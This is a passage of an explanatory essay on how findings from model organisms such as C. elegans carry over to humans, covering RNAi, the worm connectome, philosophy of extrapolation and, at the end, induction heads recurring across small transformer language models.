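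The conserved part was enough to be useful in medicine. Venetoclax, a drug that imitates proteins like EGL-1 and so blocks BCL-2, was approved for a form of leukaemia in 2016, as *Tagging of C. elegans apoptosis activator EGL-1 BH3-only* notes. But worm research could not have given its developers everything they needed to know, because CED-9 is the worm's only BCL-2-type protein, according to *Apoptosis in C. elegans*, while humans have several. An earlier drug also blocked one that keeps blood platelets alive, and patients' platelet counts fell. Venetoclax largely spares that protein.

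### RNA interference

In 1995 Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues tried to silence a worm gene, *par-1*, by injecting antisense RNA, which is complementary to the gene's messenger RNA and so should bind to it and block it. This worked in about half the animals. As a control they injected the sense strand, which has the same sequence as the messenger and so should not bind to it, but it worked just as well. *The controls that got out of control* points out that Guo and Kemphues published the result although they couldn't explain it.

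Andrew Fire suspected a contaminant, because the usual method of making RNA in a test tube also produces a little double-stranded RNA, in which a sense and an antisense strand are already paired. In 1998 Fire, Craig Mello and their colleagues compared purified single strands with double-stranded RNA they had made deliberately. The double-stranded RNA was far more effective at silencing genes. When they used it against *mex-3*, a gene that is very active in the worm's gonads and early embryos, the gene's messenger RNA largely disappeared. A few molecules per cell were enough. That is too few to block each copy of a messenger RNA individually, so the cell's own machinery had to be responsible for most of the silencing.

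Biologists call this RNA interference. *A Pre- and Co-Knockdown of RNAseT Enzyme, Eri-1* describes how an enzyme called Dicer cuts the double-stranded RNA into pieces 21 to 23 bases long, which mark any matching messenger RNA for destruction.

Fire and Mello had explained an effect that other biologists had already seen in other organisms. *RNAi turns 25* recounts how researchers gave petunias an extra gene for purple colour and got paler flowers, because the plants silenced both the added gene and their own. Researchers soon found RNA interference in insects and other animals too. Baker's yeast doesn't have it, according to *RNA Interference in Insects*, so the Eri-1 paper overstates its reach in calling it highly conserved among all eukaryotes. In the worm itself, it works less well in neurons than in other cells.

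In mammals the method at first seemed to fail. Many viruses produce long double-stranded RNA when they multiply, and most mammalian cells react to double-stranded RNA longer than about 30 base pairs as if a virus had infected them. One enzyme shuts down production of nearly all proteins, another breaks down RNA indiscriminately, and the cell may die. The targeted protein becomes scarcer, but so do most others, so the researcher learns nothing about that gene.

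In 2000 researchers used long RNA to silence single genes in mouse eggs and early embryos, which lack the antiviral response. This suggested that mammals also had the silencing machinery. The next year Thomas Tuschl's group in Göttingen got around the response in human cells. They knew from work with extracts of fly embryos that the short pieces do the silencing, so they made pieces 21 bases long and put them into the cells. These were too short to set off the antiviral response but long enough to silence the matching gene.

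Human cells have RNA interference, but Fire and Mello's technique had to be changed to show it. A biologist who had tried their exact method on ordinary human cells in 1999 could easily have concluded that humans don't have the mechanism. In 2018 US regulators approved the first drug that works by RNA interference, for a hereditary nerve disease.

### A worm peculiarity that wasn't

In 1993 Victor Ambros's and Gary Ruvkun's laboratories described a worm gene, *lin-4*, that produces an RNA of about 22 bases instead of a protein. This RNA binds to the messenger RNA of another gene, *lin-14*, and reduces the amount of protein the cell makes from it. The drop in protein lets the larva's cells move past the first stage of growth. Mutants without *lin-4* repeat the cell divisions of that stage.

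For seven years nobody found another gene like it, in the worm or anywhere else, and many biologists regarded it as an oddity. In 2000 Ruvkun's laboratory reported a second one, *let-7*, which controls a later stage. This time the researchers looked for it in other species, and they found the same small RNA in humans, flies, molluscs and many other animals, but not in sponges, yeast, plants, or jellyfish and their relatives.

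By the end of 2001, three groups had found dozens of similar RNAs in worms, flies and human cells. Biologists call them microRNAs, and humans have hundreds. Even *lin-4* turned out to have relatives in flies and mammals. *Visualization of scientific production in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a study of publications up to 2023, ranks Ambros's 1993 paper as the second most cited work in worm research, with 9,158 citations.

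Researchers found no match for *lin-4* outside worms between 1993 and 2000. A sequence of 22 bases is very hard to recognise in another species, particularly if it has changed a little, and in 1993 there were no complete animal genomes to search. *let-7* has changed less, and by 2000 researchers could look for it in the fly genome and most of the human genome. The seven years without a match were therefore weak evidence that *lin-4* was peculiar to worms. When a finding has no known counterpart elsewhere, the strength of that evidence depends greatly on whether researchers had a good way to look for one.

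### The map of 1986

While Sulston followed cells, John White and others in Brenner's group traced the connections between neurons. They cut worms into extremely thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and followed each neuron from one photograph to the next. They had hoped to use a computer for this, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were too little, so they marked the prints by hand with coloured pens. The project took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

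The wiring diagram, published in 1986, contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another; about 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between cells; and about 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. Such a diagram is now called a connectome.

The wiring diagram combined slices from five worms, so it was not a map of any single worm. Later studies found that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the diagram also had a major gap in its coverage of the nerve cord along the belly, which some researchers had filled by assuming that a few neurons were typical of the rest.

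But even a perfect map would not have been enough to predict behaviour. The photographs didn't show how strong a connection was or whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron, whereas a neural network's weights give both. The chemistry isn't always a reliable guide either. One temperature-sensing neuron has what it needs to inhibit its neighbour with one substance, yet it excites the neighbour by releasing another.

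Neurons can also change roles. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded neural activity in moving worms and found that the relation between some neurons' activity and the worm's behaviour depends on the worm's state.

### Switching on one neuron at a time

The most direct way to learn how a neuron affects others is to activate it and watch them. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this across the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron for up to half a second and recorded the activity of the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

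In 1,310 of those pairs, about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Pairs with a direct connection on the map were more likely to pass, but many of them showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly when nothing on the map predicted it.

The researchers then simulated the experiment using the map and standard assumptions about how neurons behave. Across all pairs, the simulation's predictions were worse than always guessing the average response. Adjusting the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements improved the match, but it was still poor.

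This is partly because neurons also communicate without synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutants that can't release these substances normally, fewer neurons responded and the map matched the responses somewhat better. They found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, although biologists had thought of them mainly as slow.

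The atlas is limited by the worms used to make it, which were held still and had added genes that made them sluggish even when free. Randi and colleagues also caution that fast signalling by chemicals that diffuse between neurons may suit a very small animal, so it could be less important in a mammal's brain.

The map was still useful after the atlas. The same laboratory, led by Andrew Leifer, later built a model that could send signals only along the mapped connections and fitted it to part of the recordings. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that this model could predict responses left out of the fitting, even between neurons with no direct connection. But the model needed the recordings as well as the map, and the groups of neurons in the two matched only in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ.

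### Simulated worms in 2026

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* reports that researchers have been trying to simulate the worm for more than 25 years, with little success. David Dalrymple, who led one project in the early 2010s, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020.

The best-known effort, OpenWorm, began in 2011. Its model includes all 302 neurons, but the project's design document *DD002* (February 2026) lists some large simplifications. Every neuron is a sphere with the same four ion channels, the pores that let electric current through a cell's membrane. The modellers borrowed the channels' properties from worm muscle because they had few recordings from neurons. All chemical synapses have the same strength.

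The model has produced waves of muscle activity from head to tail, as in a crawling worm, but the researchers supplied the rhythm by sending regular pulses of current into two motor neurons and the head muscles. OpenWorm now aims to bring the simulated worm's speed and other features of its movement within 15% of a real worm's. The scripts for that comparison may not exist yet, according to the document.

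BAAIWorm, which researchers in Beijing introduced in 2024, has a simulated body that feeds information back to the neurons as it moves. It can zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but unlike a real worm, it doesn't learn. It has only 136 neurons, and the researchers could check their models of single neurons against electrical recordings for just five.

Simulations of the worm's nervous system are limited largely by a lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded from as many as 90% of a worm's neurons at once and that no simulation included neuropeptides. They also describe a project that trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. The networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

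In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, researchers propose mapping molecules, wiring and activity in the same animals, because existing data come from different worms and are hard to combine. The data are still incomplete, and *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (October 2026) lists this among the central barriers to simulating nervous systems.

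Even a simulated worm that moved perfectly might not work like a real one. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's legs and body to the worm's sensory neurons, left the wiring unchanged, and trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the wiring can't have contained instructions for walking, and the trained network must have produced the fly-like movement. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's wiring.

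*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) compared the worm's wiring with random versions on a set of computing tasks, and the random versions often did better. This doesn't count heavily against the worm's wiring, because its nervous system didn't evolve to do those tasks.

A fairer test is whether the real wiring helps predict what the worm's own neurons do. When Leifer's group replaced the real map in their model with a scrambled one, the model's predictions became much worse.

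## What the four organisms show about when findings carry over

Some findings from the four organisms hold almost unchanged in humans, and others fail even in closely related species. The table lists eleven findings that a biologist might have extrapolated to humans.

| Organism | Finding | Level of description | Did it carry over to humans? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Each codon stands for a particular amino acid | Detailed rule | Yes, with rare exceptions | Changing one codon alters almost every protein |
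| *E. coli* | A gene with a good promoter is on unless something blocks it | Broad principle | No | Chromatin keeps human genes off by default |
| *E. coli* | A particular set of proteins copies DNA | Parts | Mostly no, though the steps are similar | Much of the machinery probably evolved twice |
| Yeast | The kinase Cdc2 drives cells into division | Part and its role | Yes, but animals split its work between two kinases | Division depends on such kinases in all eukaryotes |
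| Yeast | Extra Sir2 lengthens life | Effect on the whole organism | Probably not | The enzyme's chemistry is the same, but yeast ages in its own way |
| *Drosophila* | Hox genes determine what each body region becomes | Parts and their role | Yes | Flies and mammals inherited them from a common ancestor |
| *Drosophila* | A gradient of Bicoid protein lays out the head and thorax | Mechanism | No, and not to most insects either | The gene evolved within the flies |
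| *Drosophila* | Spätzle activates Toll, which frees a gene regulator | Pathway | The steps inside the cell did, but the trigger didn't | Human receptors bind to microbes directly |
| *Drosophila* | The number of X chromosomes determines sex | Trigger of a pathway | No | Different lineages evolved different triggers |
| *C. elegans* | Four proteins, acting in order, kill a cell | Parts and their connections | The parts did, the connections only partly | Mammals send the signal through the mitochondria |
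| *C. elegans* | Double-stranded RNA silences the matching gene | Mechanism | Yes, once researchers changed the technique | Human cells have the machinery but also treat long RNA as a virus |

### Patterns and exceptions

Processes that much of the cell depends on carried over more often than recent adaptations. Every protein depends on the genetic code, which is nearly the same in *E. coli* and people, whereas most insects lack Bicoid. DNA copying is just as basic, but the proteins that do it in *E. coli* and people are largely unrelated. So a biologist extrapolating from a basic process can be more confident that the target organism carries out the same process than that it uses the same proteins.

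Parts carried over more often than the connections between them, as in cell death. This makes sense because a change in either of two connected proteins can break the connection. If each protein has an independent chance *q* of keeping the shape it needs, the chance that their connection survives is only *q*². Toll is an exception, because the connected steps inside the cell carried over but one part, Spätzle, did not.

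Broad principles usually carried over better than details, partly because fewer differences between species can make a broad claim false. But broad claims are also less useful for making predictions. Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, note that extrapolating how much a chemical raises the risk of cancer requires a closer match between species than extrapolating that it raises the risk at all. There are exceptions to the pattern: almost all of the 64 entries in the genetic code hold in people, and the very broad claim that genes are on unless something blocks them is false of animals.

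### Generative entrenchment

The philosopher William Wimsatt argues that the more the rest of an organism depends on a feature, the more evolution tends to preserve it, which would explain why basic features change slowly. He calls this dependence generative entrenchment. Suppose a mutation alters a protein, and each process that depends on the protein has an independent 90% chance of still working. If only one process depends on it, the organism has a 90% chance of escaping harm. If 50 do, the chance is about 0.5%. Crick's explanation of why the genetic code rarely changes is an extreme case of the same argument.

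Levy and Currie (2015) rely on the same idea in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* when they write that it is usually safe to assume that more basic features change less. Bicoid is a problem for that assumption. It is deeply entrenched, because a *Drosophila* embryo needs it to form a head and thorax, but it evolved recently.

A likely explanation is that later genes depend on a signal at the front of the embryo, whatever supplies it, so a new gene can take over if its signal is similar enough. Toll also fits this explanation, and so does sex determination, which flies and humans start differently but continue with related genes. The trigger of a pathway may therefore be easier to replace than the steps that follow. But cell death doesn't fit, because worms and mammals start that pathway with similar proteins and differ in the middle.

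Entrenchment makes change unlikely, not impossible. Fruit flies even survived the loss of telomerase.

### Shared ancestry as evidence

Philosophers disagree about why a study of one species should count as evidence about another at all. Levy and Currie approach the question by comparing model organisms with theoretical models, such as the one the mathematician Vito Volterra published in 1926. Volterra's son-in-law, a marine biologist, had noticed that predatory fish in the Adriatic were relatively more common just after the First World War, when there had been almost no fishing. Volterra described the prey population *V* and the predator population *P* with two equations:

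dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *a* is how readily predators catch them, *b* is how efficiently predators turn food into offspring, and *m* is the predators' death rate. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, with an average of m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. Fishing that removes both at a rate *f* lowers *r* to r − f and raises *m* to m + f. The average number of prey therefore rises to (m + f)/(ab), and the average number of predators falls to (r − f)/a. When fishing stops, the predators recover at the expense of the prey, as they did in the Adriatic. (Levy and Currie accidentally reverse the effect of fishing in their summary.)

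Volterra chose every term in his equations, so he could check whether real fish had the features that produced the result. Biologists can't do that with a fruit fly, because they didn't design it and don't know all its features. Levy and Currie argue that biologists treat the fly as a specimen of a wider class, and often think it is typical of that class because its members share ancestry.

One of their examples is the colossal squid, which weighs about half a ton and lives too deep for anyone to study its feeding directly. In 2010 two biologists estimated how fast it uses energy from measurements of smaller squid in the same family. If the smaller relatives share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and if so, the colossal squid probably inherited it. The biologists concluded that it needs much less food than other top predators in the Southern Ocean, and so probably waits for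 its prey instead of chasing it.

Evidence from other organisms can also support an extrapolation. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used experiments on the giant nerve fibre of a common squid to explain how nerve impulses work. They suggested that the mechanism might be general, because sodium and potassium were already known to have similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and even algae.

Biologists can also look for a feature directly in the target. Levy and Currie don't count this as inference from the model organism, because researchers used the organism only to get an idea of what to look for. By that standard, several successes in the table were not extrapolations in the end, including Hox genes, which biologists found in mice themselves.

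Shared ancestry is a weaker guide for bacteria. They often pick up genes from other lineages, so their genes can have a different history from the rest of the cell. Some microbiologists therefore doubt that findings in *E. coli* generalise even to other single-celled organisms. And some experiments don't rely on ancestry at all. In 2012 researchers selected yeast for larger size until it formed clumps of many cells. They were using yeast to study how multicellular life can begin, much as Volterra used his equations.

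### Model organisms as representations

Ankeny and Leonelli agree that assumptions about shared ancestry are essential but deny that ancestry alone makes model organisms distinctive. In their view, a model organism represents other species somewhat as a map represents a country, and researchers need a key to translate the organism's features into those of the other species. Researchers develop this key, along with standard strains and methods, over years of shared work.

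The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refinement by the philosopher Lorenzo Sartori, who distinguishes broad keys from local ones. A broad key is a general assumption about how an organism relates to its targets, while a local key links one specific property to another. Only a local key can justify claiming that a particular result is accurate. When biologists first matched the worm's CED-3 with the mammalian enzyme ICE, for example, they had the right broad key but the wrong local one.

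Ankeny and Leonelli also distinguish between how plausible a model organism is and how much evidence supports it. An organism is plausible as a model when enough researchers take it seriously and it fits their existing questions, knowledge and methods. *C. elegans* was plausible before anyone knew much about how many genes it shares with other animals. Researchers also came to see yeast as a plausible model of ageing, but their acceptance did not make it a good model.

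The two views differ less in practice than in theory, because a biologist on either side still needs evidence that the particular finding holds in the target.

### The extrapolator's circle

The need for such evidence creates a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers study an animal because they can't learn enough by studying people. To know that the animal is a good guide, they have to know that the relevant process works the same way in people. But if they already knew that, they wouldn't need the animal.

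*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a schematic version. Suppose X causes Y in one population by first causing Z. To check that the same process operates in another population, researchers might establish there that X causes Z and that Z causes Y. They would then already know that X causes Y in the second population, so they would not need the evidence from the first.

One response is to assume that findings carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, because they don't yet know of any differences between the species. Another response is to use animals only as a source of hypotheses, and LaFollette and Shanks (1995) considered animal analogies extremely valuable for this purpose. But researchers often use animals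 because they can't test the hypothesis in people.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the whole process in the animal, then compare it with the human process only at stages where an important difference is likely. For Reiss (2017), a difference is important if it affects a feature that makes the cause produce its effect. The digestive system, for example, can be such a feature when the cause is a poison. The best stages to compare are bottlenecks near the end of the process, meaning stages that any effect must pass through. Any earlier difference that matters should show up there, so researchers don't have to examine every earlier stage.

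### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce in spoiled food. Researchers found that it caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically give people aflatoxin to find out whether humans respond to it more like rats or mice.

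The researchers compared several stages:

1. **Early processing.** Mice, rats and humans all begin to break down aflatoxin in a similar way, and mice do so faster.
2. **Detoxification.** Mice then make the products harmless very effectively, but rats and humans don't.
3. **Damage to DNA.** In rats' liver cells, a product of aflatoxin attaches to DNA at the base guanine. The resulting complexes are called DNA adducts.
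4. **Mutation.** In cells with these adducts, the pair guanine–cytosine often changes to adenine–thymine. Researchers saw this in living rats, and in bacteria and human cells in the laboratory.
5. **Cancer genes.** Rats that had received aflatoxin had the same mutations in active cancer-promoting genes, and untreated rats didn't.

They concluded that rats were the better guide, without anyone having to follow the process in people from the first exposure to a tumour. The link between the damage and cancer came from the rats, and the human cells were evidence that similar damage occurs in people. Human cells also had more adducts than rats did, so the danger to people might be even greater. But Trott warns that this compares human cells in a dish with cells in living rats.

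The method depends on knowing where differences are likely. Steel expects them in metabolism because the way a body processes a chemical often determines whether the chemical causes cancer. That knowledge comes from other cases, so the method works less well in a field where researchers have made few comparisons.

Its conclusion is also modest. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009) sets out the theorem Steel relies on. Suppose aflatoxin causes cancer in rats and no part of the process works in the opposite direction. Then aflatoxin causes cancer in humans if the process is intact in at least some of them. If a fraction *p* of people have the intact process, and it raises their risk by *d*, the average risk rises by *p* × *d*. That increase is above zero whenever *p* is, but it could be tiny. Russo adds that the theorem doesn't identify the human mechanism, since different mechanisms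 can produce the same pattern of risk.

However, aflatoxin reportedly does cause cancer in infant mice, so the contrast between mice and rats may depend on age. Drugs that act early in cancer development protected animals from aflatoxin but gave people no significant protection in clinical trials. Knowing that a poison works similarly in two species was not enough to predict that a treatment would also work similarly.

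Khosrowi identifies a limit that matters more for prediction. When neither the cause nor the effect has occurred in the target, there are no late stages to compare. With aflatoxin, people had already eaten it and developed cancer, so the question was whether one had caused the other. Economists have this problem with a new policy, and AI safety researchers have it with a model that nobody has built. Khosrowi argues that the statistical data economists prefer can't solve the problem, and suggests that they also consider qualitative evidence.

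### Agreement between species

Some critics reject this whole approach. Wilde and Parkkinen read LaFollette and Shanks as holding that mechanisms in animals and people always differ too much for such comparisons to establish anything about people. They find the same view in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013).

Wilde and Parkkinen reply that a result is less likely to be a quirk of one species if it also appears in very different species. Their example is benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke and coal tar. It causes tumours in mice, rats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks. Researchers also found one of the expected DNA adducts in chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the chemical as carcinogenic to humans even though studies of cancer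 in people were insufficient on their own.

The same reasoning applies to some of the findings in the table. Researchers found a counterpart of the gene *cdc2* in a distantly related yeast before they found the human version, and checking beetles would have shown that Bicoid is peculiar to flies.

But Sir2 also seemed to pass this test, until other researchers found flaws in the original worm and fly experiments. Agreement between species is strong evidence only if each result is sound and researchers would have been just as likely to publish a disagreement.

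### Selective memory

Famous cases are a biased sample for a similar reason. Suppose half of 100 findings carry over, and textbooks include half of the successes but only one in 20 of the failures. A reader would learn of 25 successes and two or three failures, and might conclude that about 90% of findings carry over. The table at the start of this section can't be used to calculate a success rate either, because its findings were chosen to illustrate particular points.

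The yeast replacements by Kachroo, Marcotte and colleagues are much better evidence than a list of famous successes, because the researchers also counted the failures. Just under half of the replacements worked, and knowing that rate helps someone decide whether to trust the next extrapolation.

Even so, how often human genes work in yeast doesn't measure how often findings about yeast hold in humans. A more direct test would be to take every finding from a given year about, say, cell death in worms and check whether it holds in mammals, including the findings that nobody had thought worth following up.

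### Organisms reused for new questions

An organism with a good record in one field can still be a poor choice in another. Kaplan (2025), in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists choose animals mostly for cost, convenience and custom, and rarely because they are representative. The problem is worst when researchers borrow an organism from another field because it was successful there and the methods already exist. Kaplan therefore considers many neuroscience studies a weak basis for extrapolation.

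This is consistent with the 20 criteria for choosing an organism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces from Dietrich and colleagues. Most concern matters such as supply, cost, training and available methods. Only a few, such as comparative and translational potential, directly concern what the organism can show about other species.

Yeast is an example from outside neuroscience. It was an excellent guide to cell division, and biologists who turned to studying ageing could use the same strains and methods. But that success was no reason to think that the number of daughter cells a yeast cell produces has much to do with how people age.

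Reusing an organism to study a new question can also go well, as it did when biologists who had used flies to study inheritance began using them to study development and immunity. Their discoveries became informative about mammals when researchers looked for the same genes in mammals and tested what those genes did. Kaplan similarly recommends that neuroscientists pay closer attention to evolution and to data that compare species.

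## Small transformers: attention heads that recur from model to model

Interpretability researchers have started to compare transformers as biologists compare species, by looking for the same part in different models. Their best candidate for a shared mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. Anthropic discovered it in 2021 in two-layer transformers, and researchers have since found it in models of many sizes from several developers. Models vary far more in how heavily they rely on it and what they use it for.

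### How an induction head works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer of the network adds information to that list. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. A head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight, or attention, the head gives that token when copying information.

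*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses the sequence A B C A B as an example. The obvious continuation is C, and two heads in different layers work together to produce it:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, marks each token with the one before it. The token C now carries the mark "preceded by B".
2. At the second B, the induction head compares its query with the earlier tokens and finds the best match at C, because of that mark.
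3. The induction head copies C, which makes the model more likely to predict C next.

The rule works for any tokens, even random ones that never appeared together in training, but it can also make a model's predictions worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after induction heads formed. The model got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that keeps recurring, but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

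To find induction heads, researchers usually give a model a random sequence of N tokens twice in a row. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define a head's induction score as

I = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the share of the head's attention at token i that goes to token j. In the second copy, token i repeats token i − N, so token i − N + 1 is the token that followed it the first time. A head that always puts all its attention on that token scores 1.

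### From two layers to many

The transformers in the 2021 study had one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately in ordinary transformers. Induction heads formed only in the two-layer models, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 transformers through training, including much larger ones with MLPs. They wanted to explain in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They measured it as the difference between the model's average error at the 50th and 500th tokens. In every model with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training. On their scale, 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about e^0.4, or 1.5, times the probability it gives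 the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed during the same short period.

Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. In one experiment they changed how heads compute their keys, replacing the key k(j) for each token with

s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j − 1)

where training sets s somewhere between 0 and 1. This puts information about the previous token directly into the key, so an induction head no longer needs help from another layer. One-layer models then made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier. In another experiment, the researchers switched off individual heads in trained models. Almost all the in-context learning in the small models without MLPs turned out to come from induction heads.

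They did not switch off heads in their largest models. Because small and large models changed in similar ways during training, they argued that the simplest explanation was that the mechanism was the same. They described this evidence as correlational and warned that other mechanisms might take over later in training.

### Heads that learn from examples

"In-context learning" also has a narrower, more common meaning, which is the ability to solve a new problem from a few solved examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations. Other researchers had traced this ability to function vector heads, whose output represents the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. When they then inserted the heads' average output from correct prompts, the model could often do the task anyway.

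Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap. But function vector heads also tended to have fairly high induction scores, so earlier researchers who removed induction heads probably removed some function vector heads as well.

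When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the best function vector heads, models with over a billion parameters solved about as many tasks as they did with random heads removed. Removing function vector heads but sparing the best induction heads hurt performance much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, so anyone who studied only that model would have overestimated how much larger models use induction heads for these tasks.

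The 2022 result held on its own measure, the difference in error between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. The mistake was assuming that an explanation of one kind of in-context learning would also explain the other. Biologists made a similar mistake with "ageing" in yeast and animals.

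In the Pythia models, a family of open models for research, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex mechanism, but they didn't test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

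How developers build a model also affects how much it relies on induction heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models of up to 3 billion parameters on the same text. One was an ordinary transformer, one started with a few layers and grew by copying them, and one ran some of its layers twice. When the researchers removed induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more of their ability to learn from examples than the ordinary one did. Most strong induction heads in the grown model descended from heads that were already strong before the copying, and the copies then developed separately. These copies are perhaps the closest thing in AI to paralogs, or duplicated genes.

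### Five ways for two models to share a mechanism

Orthologs count as the same gene because they share an ancestor. It is less clear what it means for two separately trained models to have the same attention head. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence. The table applies them to induction heads.

| Kind of correspondence | What the two models have in common | Do induction heads show it? |
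|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job | Yes, in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training | Yes, if the training settings are similar |
| Positional | The component is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Only roughly |
| Relational | The component works with the same other components | Yes, with previous-token heads |
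| Configurational | The component has a similar structure in the model's weights | There is some evidence |

Trott considers the functional kind the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same and treats the others as further evidence. Separating the kinds is useful because two mechanisms can match in some ways and not in others, as those for cell death in worms and mammals do.

The evidence for the configurational kind is recent. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) introduces a measure of how strongly a head's weights tie it to token positions. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the ten strongest induction heads always had low values. This makes sense because an induction head has to match tokens wherever they are. But other heads had low values too, so the measure can't identify induction heads by itself.

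### The same head in 36 small models

Trott tested the developmental and positional kinds on previous-token heads, which are simple enough to form even in very small models. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size. The versions differed in their random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting weights, among other things. He examined each of the 36 models at 16 points in training.

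At each point, he gave the model ten stories of about 1,000 words and measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token. In all four sizes, heads that specialised in this appeared at about 1,000 steps, when the model had processed roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all 36 models. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores.

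The correlation between two models' curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The close match in the timing of the rise is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that rise once and then level off will be highly correlated.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest models, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, they tended only loosely to be around the middle layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar result for three other models, two of them Pythia models. Each had exactly one extremely specialised previous-token head, but it was in layer 6 in one model, layer 3 in another and layer 5 in the third.

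Testing several models from one family can show that a finding doesn't depend on a model's random starting weights, which studying a single model cannot. But all the Pythia models share an architecture, training text and most training settings, so comparing them is more like comparing animals from one inbred strain than comparing species. Trott presents the test as a minimum, because findings that didn't generalise even here would have little hope of generalising to harder cases. He also measured only where the heads direct their attention, and did not test whether the models depend on them.

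The shared settings may even explain why the heads appeared at the same time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different settings and found that induction heads form after about

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates to the weights, where B is the number of text passages per update, C is the length of each passage in tokens, and T is a constant of about 574,000. Doubling B therefore makes the heads appear after about 23% fewer updates. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. If previous-token heads follow a similar rule, models that process the same amount of text per update will agree about timing whatever their size, and a family trained with other settings could have a different timetable.

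### Convergence without inheritance

In most cases, induction heads arise separately in each model, as wings did in bats and insects, so "conserved" is the wrong word for them. Trott's 36 models started from different random weights, and none of them inherited a head from another. The models shared an architecture in which such heads can form and a task, predicting text, in which they are useful.

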